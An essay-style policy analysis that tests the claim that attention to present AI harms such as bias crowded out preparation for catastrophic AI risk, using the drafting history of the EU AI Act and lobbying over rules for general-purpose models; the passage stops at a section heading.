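# Does a Focus on Present AI Harms Crowd Out Preparation for Catastrophic AI Risk?

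## What is the claim, who makes it, and whom do they blame?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, standards and public bodies that governments use to try to limit harm from AI. The people who work on it are roughly divided over which harms to put first. One group concentrates on present harms, such as hiring tools that mark down women, companies that infer customers' illnesses from their shopping, and fraudsters who use cloned voices. The other concentrates on catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or comparable damage and, at the extreme, human extinction. Such a catastrophe could happen because someone misuses AI, for example to make a biological weapon, or because people lose control of it.

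In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) calls work on present harms AI ethics and work on catastrophic risk AI safety, and says they differ mostly in emphasis. He wants to drop the older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", because by 2024 many leading experts thought that AI able to rival humanity for control might arrive within the decade.

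The better-known complaint is the distraction argument, which people focused on present harms make against people focused on catastrophic risk. They say that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from the harm AI is doing now, and that it suits technology companies that would like to avoid rules today. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru made it at a conference that summer.

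The reverse distraction claim is that attention to present harms draws effort away from catastrophic risk. Its proponents say legislators wrote AI law around discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, and neglected the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. The alleged effect is called crowding out, meaning that one concern gets less attention, money, staff or law because another gets more. Lopsided priorities alone don't show crowding out. If a legislature has passed ten laws on deepfakes and none on AI-designed pathogens, the deepfake laws may not be the reason for the gap.

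### The claim in premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the original distraction argument into premises to test it. The first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects: AI attracts more hype and investment, technology executives dominate policy discussion while pushing for self-regulation, companies steer public debate towards future risks, and politicians aim their bills at future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

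Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs between the two kinds of work may be real. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the boom and the rise in worry about extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so at least one author is not neutral in this dispute. Their questions are still good ones, and they should be asked about the reverse claim too.

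Proponents of the reverse claim have mostly made it in interviews and social-media posts, a sentence or two at a time. Anyone who wants to test it has to supply the missing steps. Built on the same plan as the original, it runs:

1. Treating AI policy mainly as a matter of present harms has these effects:
   - (a) it uses up the limited attention that politicians, officials and journalists give to AI;
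   - (b) it leads legislators to write rules around the uses of AI, and such rules miss dangers that arise apart from any listed use;
   - (c) it commits regulators' staff and legislators' time, leaving too little for frontier models;
   - (d) it ties AI regulation to one side of politics, so that the other side rejects measures against catastrophe along with the rest.
2. If it has these effects, governments prepare less for catastrophic risk than they otherwise would.

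The conclusion is that a focus on present harms crowds out preparation for catastrophe. The four mechanisms are independent, so evidence against one does not count against the others.

People usually have limited attention in mind as the mechanism, and Häggström's essay gives a simple model of it. Total attention to AI's effects on society, *T*, is the sum of attention to present harms, *a*, and attention to catastrophic risk, *b*. If *T* is fixed, each extra unit of *a* reduces *b* by one unit. But if a scandal over a welfare algorithm makes more people curious about AI in general, *T* rises too, and *b* falls only if *T* rises by less than *a*. Häggström treats the direction of the effect as an empirical question. The preliminary studies he cites test the original argument, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and they suggest spillover instead: work on present harms gained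 attention and resources in 2023, after extinction had made the headlines. The same need not hold in reverse. A reader frightened by talk of extinction may well ask what AI is doing already, but a reader annoyed by a biased hiring tool has no obvious reason to start thinking about pathogens. Survey experiments can test this directly.

Staff and legislative time are harder to expand. The University of Oxford (2024) compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. An office as small as the institute has to choose what to work on, but the comparison shows only that the government spent little on overseeing advanced AI. It would support the reverse claim if the missing money had gone to anti-discrimination work, and the two figures give no evidence that it had. Swoboda and colleagues give a better example of a trade-off,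 this one between methods. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that effort useless for preventing it.

Political association can hinder preparation for catastrophic risk even where attention and staff are plentiful. If voters or ministers come to regard "AI regulation" as the other party's project, a bill on bioweapons can fail because they see it as part of that project.

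Even where all four effects occur, premise 2 can still be false, because work on present harms may itself be preparation for worse ones. Brauner and Chan (2023) make this case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Both were volunteers behind the May 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They describe a health system's algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending to measure it. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, though nobody intended it to. People who fear loss of control expect far more capable systems to go wrong in the same way, by following a stand-in for what their designers wanted. Brauner and Chan name competitive pressure as a second cause shared by present and catastrophic harms, and they concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

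### Rules on uses and rules on models

The legal-design mechanism depends on a distinction, found in most AI legislation, between use-based and model-based regulation. Use-based regulation attaches duties to what people do with an AI system, while model-based regulation attaches them to the model and its developer, however the model is later used. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) illustrate each type with an American bill.

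Their use-based example is House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature was considering until mid-March 2025. It concerned AI that plays a part in consequential decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Their model-based example is California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A later amendment limited it to those that also cost at least $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms" and submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of them. The bill defined critical harms as certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

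Suppose a company trains a model that is good enough at programming to break into other firms' networks. If an employer buys access and uses the model to sort job applications, a use-based law on hiring applies, and someone has to check the results for discrimination. If the company keeps the model in-house and uses it for its own research (internal deployment), the hiring law doesn't apply because nobody has put the model to a use the law lists. A model-based law could apply in both cases because the training run triggers it. Premise 1(b) describes this gap in use-based laws, and the gap would exist however much attention legislators had.

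Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that use-based rules can miss the distinctive risks of frontier AI, but they also find fault with model-based rules. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that did better when it had longer to work on a question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below California's training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to companies, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. The o1-mini example is awkward for the reverse claim because a law written specifically about catastrophe can also leave gaps that attention to present harms did not cause.

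Three American law professors go further and argue that rules on present harms lay the groundwork for dealing with later dangers. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) say that legislators can amend an existing statute to meet new dangers more easily than they can start afresh. They also point to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A team looking for abusive output will also learn how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. This argument is persuasive for the kind of law they favour, which would oversee AI from design and training through to deployment. It is much less persuasive for a statute confined to hiring decisions, because testing would cover only those decisions.

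### What its proponents have said

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, is often cited in support of the reverse claim, but most of what he has said is milder. In a PBS interview, he described a division of labour. After going through fake news, polarisation and lost jobs, he said that many other people were already talking about those risks and about bias, and that he wanted to talk about superintelligent AI taking control from people. In a 2023 comment to *Rolling Stone*, which Häggström reproduces, Hinton said he thought the replacement of humanity by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than discrimination, and added that discrimination was happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later quoted the comment without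 its last fourteen words, which concern that urgency.

Another remark attributed to Hinton, that politicians will discuss discrimination and bias because they understand them, comes closer to the reverse claim. The problem, on this view, is what politicians understand. A minister knows what an unfair loan refusal is and has laws and courts to deal with it, but has never experienced anything like losing control of a machine. If that is the explanation, telling campaigners to talk less about bias would not help, because the minister would understand loss of control no better.

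Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, blames large technology companies instead. At the AI summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, he complained that a broader idea of "safety" had displaced concern about extinction. The institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* summarised his charge that these companies were shifting attention away from existential risk to put off meaningful regulation, much as the tobacco industry had done for decades. Tegmark also said that governments could and should deal with ongoing harms and catastrophic risks together. On that view, lobbyists are exploiting the broader agenda, and the people who care about discrimination benefit from this unwittingly, if at all.

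Proponents of the original argument say that technology companies talk up extinction to escape rules on present harms, while Tegmark says that companies play it down to escape rules on frontier models. Both could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times. But a lobbyist who wants no regulation at all can use either topic to oppose rules on the other, and in that case lobbying, rather than attention to either topic, blocks the legislation.

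People who want "safety" defined broadly have resisted Tegmark's point about the word. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a definition limited to future catastrophe would automatically lower the priority of research on present systems, keep experts on present harms out of political deliberation about AI safety, and let developers talk about safety while resisting effective rules. The last warning is fair, but a broad definition carries the same risk, because a company can just as easily point to its work on bias when someone asks about bioweapons.

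The most eminent group to complain of neglect is Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), whose short consensus paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first circulated in 2023 and then appeared in *Science*. The group's 25 members include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They wrote that existing governance initiatives lacked the means to prevent misuse and recklessness, and "barely address autonomous systems", meaning AI that can pursue goals and act in the world by itself. They criticized existing measures for relying on voluntary compliance, having limited geographical reach, and excluding military systems and systems still in development, but did not list attention to present harms as a weakness. They wrote that the choice between ongoing harms and emerging risks was "not a question of either/or", since the two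 often share mechanisms and solutions. Their paper therefore supports the view that governments had under-addressed frontier risks, but not the view that fairness advocates were the reason.

Direct blame is rarer, but the Paris summit of February 2025 prompted some. The summit's declaration put sustainability, inclusivity and the future of work ahead of catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who made the reverse claim bluntly when he complained that the text sidestepped weapons of mass destruction and loss of control "to instead focus on DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Mowshowitz himself spreads the blame more widely. He accuses France of using the summit to raise money and promote its own AI company, Mistral, and says that the American delegation demanded the omissions Eth objected to, then refused to sign anyway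 because of the diversity language.

Others blamed geopolitics. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* identifies the race between the United States and China as the driving force, and reports that American objections covered existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. Tegmark called the summit's ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" (Taipei Times, 2025), a complaint more about their vagueness than about which harms they named.

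Häggström looked for people on the safety side who wanted AI ethicists to step back, expecting roughly equal accusations from both sides, but found very few. He mentions Hinton's comparison and a snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. Calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. Häggström says his own sympathies lie with AI safety, and he was writing eight months before Paris, so the balance may have shifted since. His finding fits the rest of the record, in which people who think catastrophic risk is neglected tend to blame companies, governments or rivalry between states before they blame campaigners against discrimination.

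### A contest over standing

Some people who take extinction seriously object that claims of the form "X distracts from Y" are seldom about scarce attention. People don't accuse campaigners against drunk driving of distracting the public from speeding, although both causes need police time and newspaper space. The same people usually care about both, and a success for one raises the standing of the other. People make the accusation more readily when the two causes belong to rival groups, as when opponents of a new prison call it a distraction from rehabilitation. Endorsing X then means conceding that its advocates were right, which gives more weight to their other opinions.

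Envy helps explain why AI ethicists object to government action against extinction risk, since it vindicates people whom many of them regard as cranks or allies of industry. Ethicists who think the risk is imaginary also have a straightforward reason to object, because they will think money spent on it is wasted.

The objection also applies in the other direction, though less evenly. Eth's phrase about diversity is as much about a political tribe as about how effort is distributed. The tribal reading also fits some of those on the opposite side who were pleased with Paris. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, called the departure from rhetoric about existential threats a "welcome shift", and a contributor to Tech Policy Press regretted that Britain and the United States had passed up a chance to cement the marginalisation of speculative risks by signing. The tribal reading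 fits Bengio and colleagues badly, because they ask for both kinds of work and include addressing bias among the research problems they want funded. Tegmark said Paris had "guillotined" the process, but the reading fits him only in part, because his quarrel is with companies.

A contest over standing can also do damage. If a ministry picks its advisers from one camp because that camp is considered more respectable, the other camp's concerns will get less staff and less legislation. The objection is a reason to distrust the accusers' certainty, and it suggests a mechanism close to premise 1(d), but it doesn't establish whether crowding out happened.

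### What would count as evidence

Anyone who claims that attention to present harms crowded out catastrophic risk first has to show that a particular law, agency or agreement left frontier risks without adequate treatment. Adequacy has to be measured by something other than the length of the section on discrimination. The law also changes, so a complaint that was accurate about a draft in 2021 may be wrong about the law in force. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first draft of the EU's AI Act dealt with uses, but the Act now defines frontier models by thresholds, as does California's later Senate Bill 53. The European Commission can amend the EU thresholds, and California must reassess its own every year.

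A causal path is harder to find. Evidence of one might be a record of negotiators trading a clause on frontier models for one on discrimination, an agency moving staff from frontier models to discrimination, or a legislator citing existing rules on present harms as the reason for voting against new ones. The sequence of events alone will mislead. Swoboda and colleagues note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They use this to show that talk of extinction had not distracted California from present harms, but a proponent of the reverse claim could use the same facts to show that present harms had crowded out catastrophic risk. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were mixed. He worried about innovation and burdens on the state's AI companies, which are unrelated to present harms. He also said that by concentrating on the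 largest models the bill overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive, which sounds a little like a preference for looking at uses.

The last requirement is a plausible case that governments would have done more about catastrophic risk without the focus on present harms. The effort spent on present harms might instead have gone to chip factories, or not been made at all. When the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies issued a statement on AI and prosperity in 2025, Lawfare noted that it omitted both deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats and concentrated on energy supply and faster adoption. Because the statement largely left out present harms too, a focus on them is unlikely to explain why it left out catastrophic risk.

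## Why was the EU AI Act first written around uses?

The European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for and had no category for general models. If a focus on present harms ever crowded out preparation for catastrophic risk in a major law, this is the most likely case. The Commission documented its reasons at length.

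### The tiers and the list

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the draft, divided uses of AI into those with an unacceptable risk, a high risk, and a low or minimal risk. The draft banned uses in the top tier. Nobody could sell or use AI that harmed people by manipulating them subliminally or by exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people. Public authorities could not use AI to give citizens a general trustworthiness score. Police could not use live facial recognition or similar methods in public places, except in cases such as missing children and imminent terrorist attacks.

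High-risk systems were legal if their makers met certain conditions. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or if its use was listed in Annex III. The annex covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. Only the listed uses within each area counted. Under education, for example, the annex listed software for deciding admissions and for marking students, but not software for teaching them.

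Companies had no duties for most other AI, though the Commission wanted them to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. A few systems had to meet transparency rules. Chatbots had to be identified as machines, and people who published deepfakes had to label them.

A system's place in this scheme depended mainly on its "intended purpose". The European Commission's draft law, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), defined this as the use the provider intended, as set out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider was whoever developed the system, or had it developed, to market it or put it into service under their own name. In practice, a company's own description of its product strongly influenced which rules applied.

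### Two systems under the draft

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The company built it with machine learning, one of the techniques in the draft's definition of AI. On its website, the company tells employers that the tool will produce a shortlist, which establishes the tool's intended purpose. Annex III includes AI for "screening or filtering applications", so the tool is high-risk regardless of its accuracy or the company's size.

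Before the first sale, the company must set up a process for managing the risks of the tool's intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which might include an employer rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading their CVs. The company must check its training data for possible biases, and the data must be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and tell employers how well the tool performs for the kinds of people it will assess. A human must be able to override or stop the tool.

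The company then assesses its own compliance, because the draft required no outside inspector in seven of the eight areas. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on toys and kettles, and enters the tool in a public EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Breaking the rules on training data could cost it €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

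Now suppose another company trains a large language model and sells access to it as a system that can write about almost anything, without naming a particular use. One of its customers then uses the model to help make a dangerous virus.

The model counts as AI under the draft because it generates content, but helping to make a virus is not among the banned practices. The model isn't high-risk either, because it isn't a component of a lift or a medical device, and none of the eight high-risk areas concerns biology or weapons. The company therefore doesn't have to consider foreseeable misuse, since the draft requires that only for systems whose intended use makes them high-risk.

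The Commission would have had trouble closing this gap later. The draft let it add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if the new use was at least as risky as those already listed. It also had to consider how far the use had already caused harm or raised significant concerns. The European Parliament and the member states would have had to amend the law to add an area for biological research. Even then, the company could have said that it never intended its model for biological research.

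Some rules did apply to the model. Its developer had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. National authorities could also order a company to fix, withdraw or recall any AI system that endangered health or safety, even one that complied with every rule. A government with good evidence about the virus could have used this power, but only once the model was on the market, and the draft did not oblige the developer to look for the danger beforehand. A recall also does little good after people have downloaded a model or saved its answers. The European Commission expected each country to need between one and 25 full-time staff to enforce the whole law, which would have left few authorities able to investigate a model's knowledge of virology.

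The same gap weakened the protection of job applicants. If a start-up builds a CV screener on a general model and sells it under its own name, the start-up is the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for training data it may never have seen. The model may have learned from that data to mark down women, but its developer has none of the high-risk duties. Someone who cared only about discrimination would therefore have had a good reason to regulate general models too, which counts against the idea that concern about discrimination led the Commission to leave them out.

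### Where "intended purpose" came from

The European Commission wrote in its memorandum that it had based the high-risk classification on intended purpose "in line with existing product safety legislation". European product law starts from what a manufacturer says a product is for. Legislators set essential requirements for products of that kind, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer then shows that its product complies, sometimes with the help of an independent inspector, and adds the CE mark. National authorities monitor the market and remove dangerous goods.

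The draft AI Act had all of these parts. They suit a lift, whose maker can say in advance what people will do with it, but they suit a general language model badly because its selling point is that customers can find their own uses for it.

The EU's legal powers also favoured a law about products. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits measures to make the single market work. It argued that some member states were already considering their own AI rules and that differences between them would hamper trade. The European Parliament provisionally assigned the proposal to its committee on the internal market and consumer protection, according to the legislative briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. Limits on EU powers explain why the draft excluded AI made or used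 only for military purposes, an omission that matters for catastrophic risk. The Commission justified the exclusion by pointing to the separate treaty rules on foreign and security policy.

But the treaty didn't force the Commission to regulate uses. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, is based on the forerunner of Article 114 and requires companies to register a substance once they make or import a tonne of it a year. A rule for AI models above a certain amount of training computation would work in much the same way. The final AI Act is also based mainly on Article 114, and it includes rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations. The Commission probably focused on uses more out of habit than legal necessity. It already had a working template for regulating products with a particular purpose, with standards bodies and inspectors in place.

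The Commission also considered cost. It had compared options ranging from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk. Requirements for every system would have covered the language model, but a developer could have met rules designed for hiring tools without testing whether the model could help with pathogens. The Commission chose compulsory rules only for high-risk systems and said this would keep compliance costs to a minimum. Most respondents to its public consultation had supported a risk-based approach, and the Commission reported that they wanted risks assessed sector by sector and case by case. Of the 1,215 contributions, 352 came from companies and business associations. Nothing in the Commission's account of this choice suggests that it considered rules on advanced models and dropped them to make room for rules on discrimination.

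### What the drafters could have foreseen

Until about 2020, most people in government could reasonably think of AI as a collection of separate tools. One program recognised faces, another scored loan applications, and neither could do both. It made sense then to write a law that regulated each tool according to its use.

This picture was already out of date when the Commission published its draft. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier, in June 2020, and that one model could write essays, translate and produce simple code. But it constantly made things up, and hardly anyone outside the technology industry had used it. There was no good evidence that it could help a would-be bioterrorist. Even an official who knew about GPT-3 would have needed some foresight to see it as a public danger.

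The Commission called its proposal "future-proof", and the proposal let it add new techniques to the definition of AI and new uses to Annex III. But it made no plan for systems without a particular intended use. The technology of 2021 makes this omission easier to understand, although the problem was already visible. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a revised draft from that November, added an article on general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT came out.

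### The expert group's longer-term concerns

Officials had also come across the idea of catastrophic risk. In 2018 the Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, to advise it on AI. That December the group published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). Its section on "critical concerns" covered identifying people without their consent, AI that passes itself off as human, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns".

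The longer-term concerns included conscious machines, machines that make their own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that such an intelligence might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. The group described these scenarios as speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but said the harm could be very great, and it recommended spending money to understand them better. It also admitted that the passage had been "highly controversial" among its members, who had not agreed on how serious the concerns were.

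The group received more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), and delivered its final guidelines in April 2019. The final guidelines kept the longer-term concerns but described them more briefly and vaguely. They called for regular assessments of these concerns and moved the examples into a footnote, which added that many people thought them unrealistic.

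The Commission then built its draft law on other parts of the group's work. It took the duties for high-risk systems from the guidelines' main requirements, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The 2021 draft also addressed three of the five critical concerns. It banned social scoring by public authorities, restricted live biometric identification by police, and required chatbots to disclose that they were AI. Of the other two concerns, autonomous weapons fell under the military exclusion, and the longer-term concerns led to no specific rule.

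Proponents of the reverse claim can fairly cite this record. The same advisers raised concerns about privacy, manipulation and losing control of AI in one document, and only the first two were reflected in the law. But the advisers explained that they disagreed about how seriously to take the longer-term scenarios, not that they lacked the time or space for them. A ban on social scoring is also much easier to write. Lawyers can define the practice and say who may not engage in it, whereas in 2019 nobody had a workable legal test for an AI system that might escape human control.

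Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, blamed industry. He had worked on a list of "red lines", or things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The list included autonomous weapons, social scoring by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In a 2019 article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he wrote that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and he complained that the finished guidelines ignored long-term risks. This is one disappointed member's account, so it needs some caution. Still, Metzinger wanted firm rules on both present and future dangers, and the opponents he described were companies that wanted fewer firm rules of any kind.

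### Did rights advocates get the law they wanted?

Many campaigners for fairness and fundamental rights attacked the Act's design, and the product-safety model was one of their main targets. This suggests that they were not responsible for it.

In an early and influential critique, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the draft borrowed from 1980s product rules and left important decisions about people's rights to private standards bodies with little experience of such rights. Most providers would check their own systems, and a person harmed by a system would have no right under the law to complain to a regulator. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warned that a single European rulebook might prevent member states from passing stronger protections.

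The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, made a related complaint in 2022, arguing that AI systems, unlike finished factory products, pass through many hands and change along the way. It also pointed out that the people affected by AI systems had almost no role in the draft. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, had published a joint statement with more than a hundred other organisations in November 2021. They wanted organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and people to be able to seek redress. They also asked for a way to add entirely new areas to the high-risk list, which would have made it easier to include dangers nobody had listed in 2021, such as biological ones.

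These complaints are good evidence that rights advocates did not choose the law's structure. They are weaker evidence about its contents, because campaigners who win only some of their demands will still complain about the rest. Annex III looks very much like a list of the AI scandals of the preceding few years, covering reoffending, recruitment, student assessment and public benefits. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software for predicting reoffending was biased against Black defendants. In 2018 Reuters revealed that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that penalised women's CVs. An algorithm for awarding exam grades caused uproar in Britain in August 2020, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over a childcare-benefits scandal in which an algorithm had helped pick out families for investigation.

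The European Commission's documents support this reading. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published a year before the draft, opened with the risks of opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use. It proposed to call an application high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky, except that recruitment would always count. In the 2021 memorandum, the Commission wrote that it had limited Annex III to systems whose risks had "already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". This focus on present harms would have kept AI-assisted pathogens off the list in 2021 even if the list had covered biology. The penalties also support this reading, since breaking the rules on training data, which include the check for bias, carried the same maximum fine as a banned practice.

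Premise 1(b) of the reverse claim, that a focus on present harms leads legislators to write rules around uses, is therefore about half right in this case. Present harms largely determined which uses went on the list, but they do much less to explain why the Commission made a list at all. The EU's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also exists to protect fundamental rights, yet it applies to almost anyone who processes personal data rather than to a list of sensitive sectors. An AI law on that pattern could have put duties on the developer of a general model, though those duties would have concerned personal data and not viruses.

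If the draft had ignored fairness, Annex III would have lost most of its entries. It would perhaps have kept critical infrastructure and the dispatch of ambulances and fire engines, and the draft would still have covered the safety components of lifts and medical devices. A general-purpose language model would still have had no intended purpose on the list, and its developer would have had no duty to find out whether it could help someone make a virus.

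## Who brought general-purpose models into the Act, and who tried to keep them out?

After the Commission published its draft in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council, where member states negotiate under a presidency that rotates every six months, had to agree on a text. By December 2023 they had added the rules on general-purpose models that the Commission had left out. Many campaigners on present harms asked for these rules to be stricter. If they had crowded out rules on frontier models, we would expect them to have opposed or ignored the additions. The opposition came mostly from technology companies and, towards the end, from three governments.

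### Warnings before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) responded to a public consultation less than four months after the draft came out. The institute warned that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3". It wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and it objected to sorting systems by a short list of stated purposes.

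The Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks, but its main example was prejudice in GPT-3, which often produced sentences linking Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder. The institute also raised harms that hardly affect any one person but matter to a whole society, such as micro-targeted election advertising, and asked for people affected by AI to have a right to take legal action. It later used the same bias in GPT-3 to explain why the model itself needed rules, because a single flaw in a general system could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and nobody would notice until small companies had started building on the system (Future of Life Institute, 2022).

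The institute may have chosen this example because it was the best evidence available in 2021, or because officials who had just written a law about discrimination would take it seriously. Talking about bias helped people worried about catastrophe make their case, because it gave them a documented harm that came from the model itself, however people used it. A proponent of the reverse claim could still complain that they had to talk about bias to get a hearing.

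The first change to the text came in November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency of the Council. Slovenia added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The article was closer to an exemption than a set of duties. Putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act, and a company that adapted one for a regulated purpose would become the responsible provider. This favoured the original developer, but it also gave the Act a name for these systems and a place for rules about them.

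Campaigners from both camps attacked the new article together. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that the new article still failed to deal with the harms these systems cause.

### France's proposal and the industry's reply

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and proposed actual duties. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) describes the dispute using minutes and letters obtained under freedom-of-information rules. Schyns wrote it for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, so the documents it cites are better evidence than its conclusions about who won.

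Under the French proposal, developers of general-purpose systems would have checked their own compliance with milder rules than those for high-risk systems. The Commission had at first seen no need to define such systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated", but it now agreed that the Act should include them. Some member states welcomed the idea, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act.

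Google told the Commission that the proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers of general-purpose AI. In a July 2022 paper, it argued that such systems were not themselves high-risk and that some of the duties "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, Perrigo (2023) quotes Google describing them as "purpose neutral". Microsoft and its co-signatories said in an industry letter that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, because developers could not guess everything that customers would build with their software.

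That September, BSA (2022), a software lobby group that Microsoft founded, led ten trade associations in a statement that also urged the EU to reject the proposals. They said that including general-purpose AI would impose "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk products and damage open-source development. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members not to sign a BSA letter. According to Schyns, it saw no benefit for them because exempting the original developers would leave small companies to do the compliance work. The American government sided with the large companies, warning the Czech presidency in an informal paper that duties on every developer would be burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

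OpenAI also lobbied in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, by sending officials a seven-page white paper that *TIME* later obtained. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied for the EU to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), which relays *TIME*'s story, the company wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though it had capabilities that people might use in high-risk ways. OpenAI told *TIME* that policymakers had asked for its views, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. OpenAI was already promoting its safety precautions to the public, but Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now pointed out that it rejected proposals to make them a legal minimum.

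The companies had a point, because the draft required high-risk systems to have representative training data, which means little for a system that might write poems or sort job applicants. In October 2022, ten campaign groups answered this in an open letter to members of the European Parliament (MEPs), *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), which proposed dividing the work. The original developer would manage risks, govern the training data, document the system and test its accuracy and robustness. The organisation using it for something sensitive would arrange human oversight and run any further tests needed for that use.

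The signatories included European Digital Rights, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, along with the Future of Life Institute. They went further than the French proposal, asking that developers of general-purpose systems meet every requirement the draft imposed on high-risk systems, regardless of how their products reached customers. They gave extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaked personal data as examples, and did not mention pathogens. But the high-risk requirements covered foreseeable misuse, so a developer bound by them would have had some reason to ask whether its model could help someone make a virus.

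The Council settled its position, known as the general approach, in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. It accepted that developers of general-purpose systems should have duties, which denied the companies the exclusion they wanted, but it put off deciding what those duties would be. Before any applied, the Commission would have to consult and assess the likely effects, a process Schyns expected to take at least a year and a half. A developer could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it had no good reason to expect misuse.

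### Parliament and the April 2023 brief

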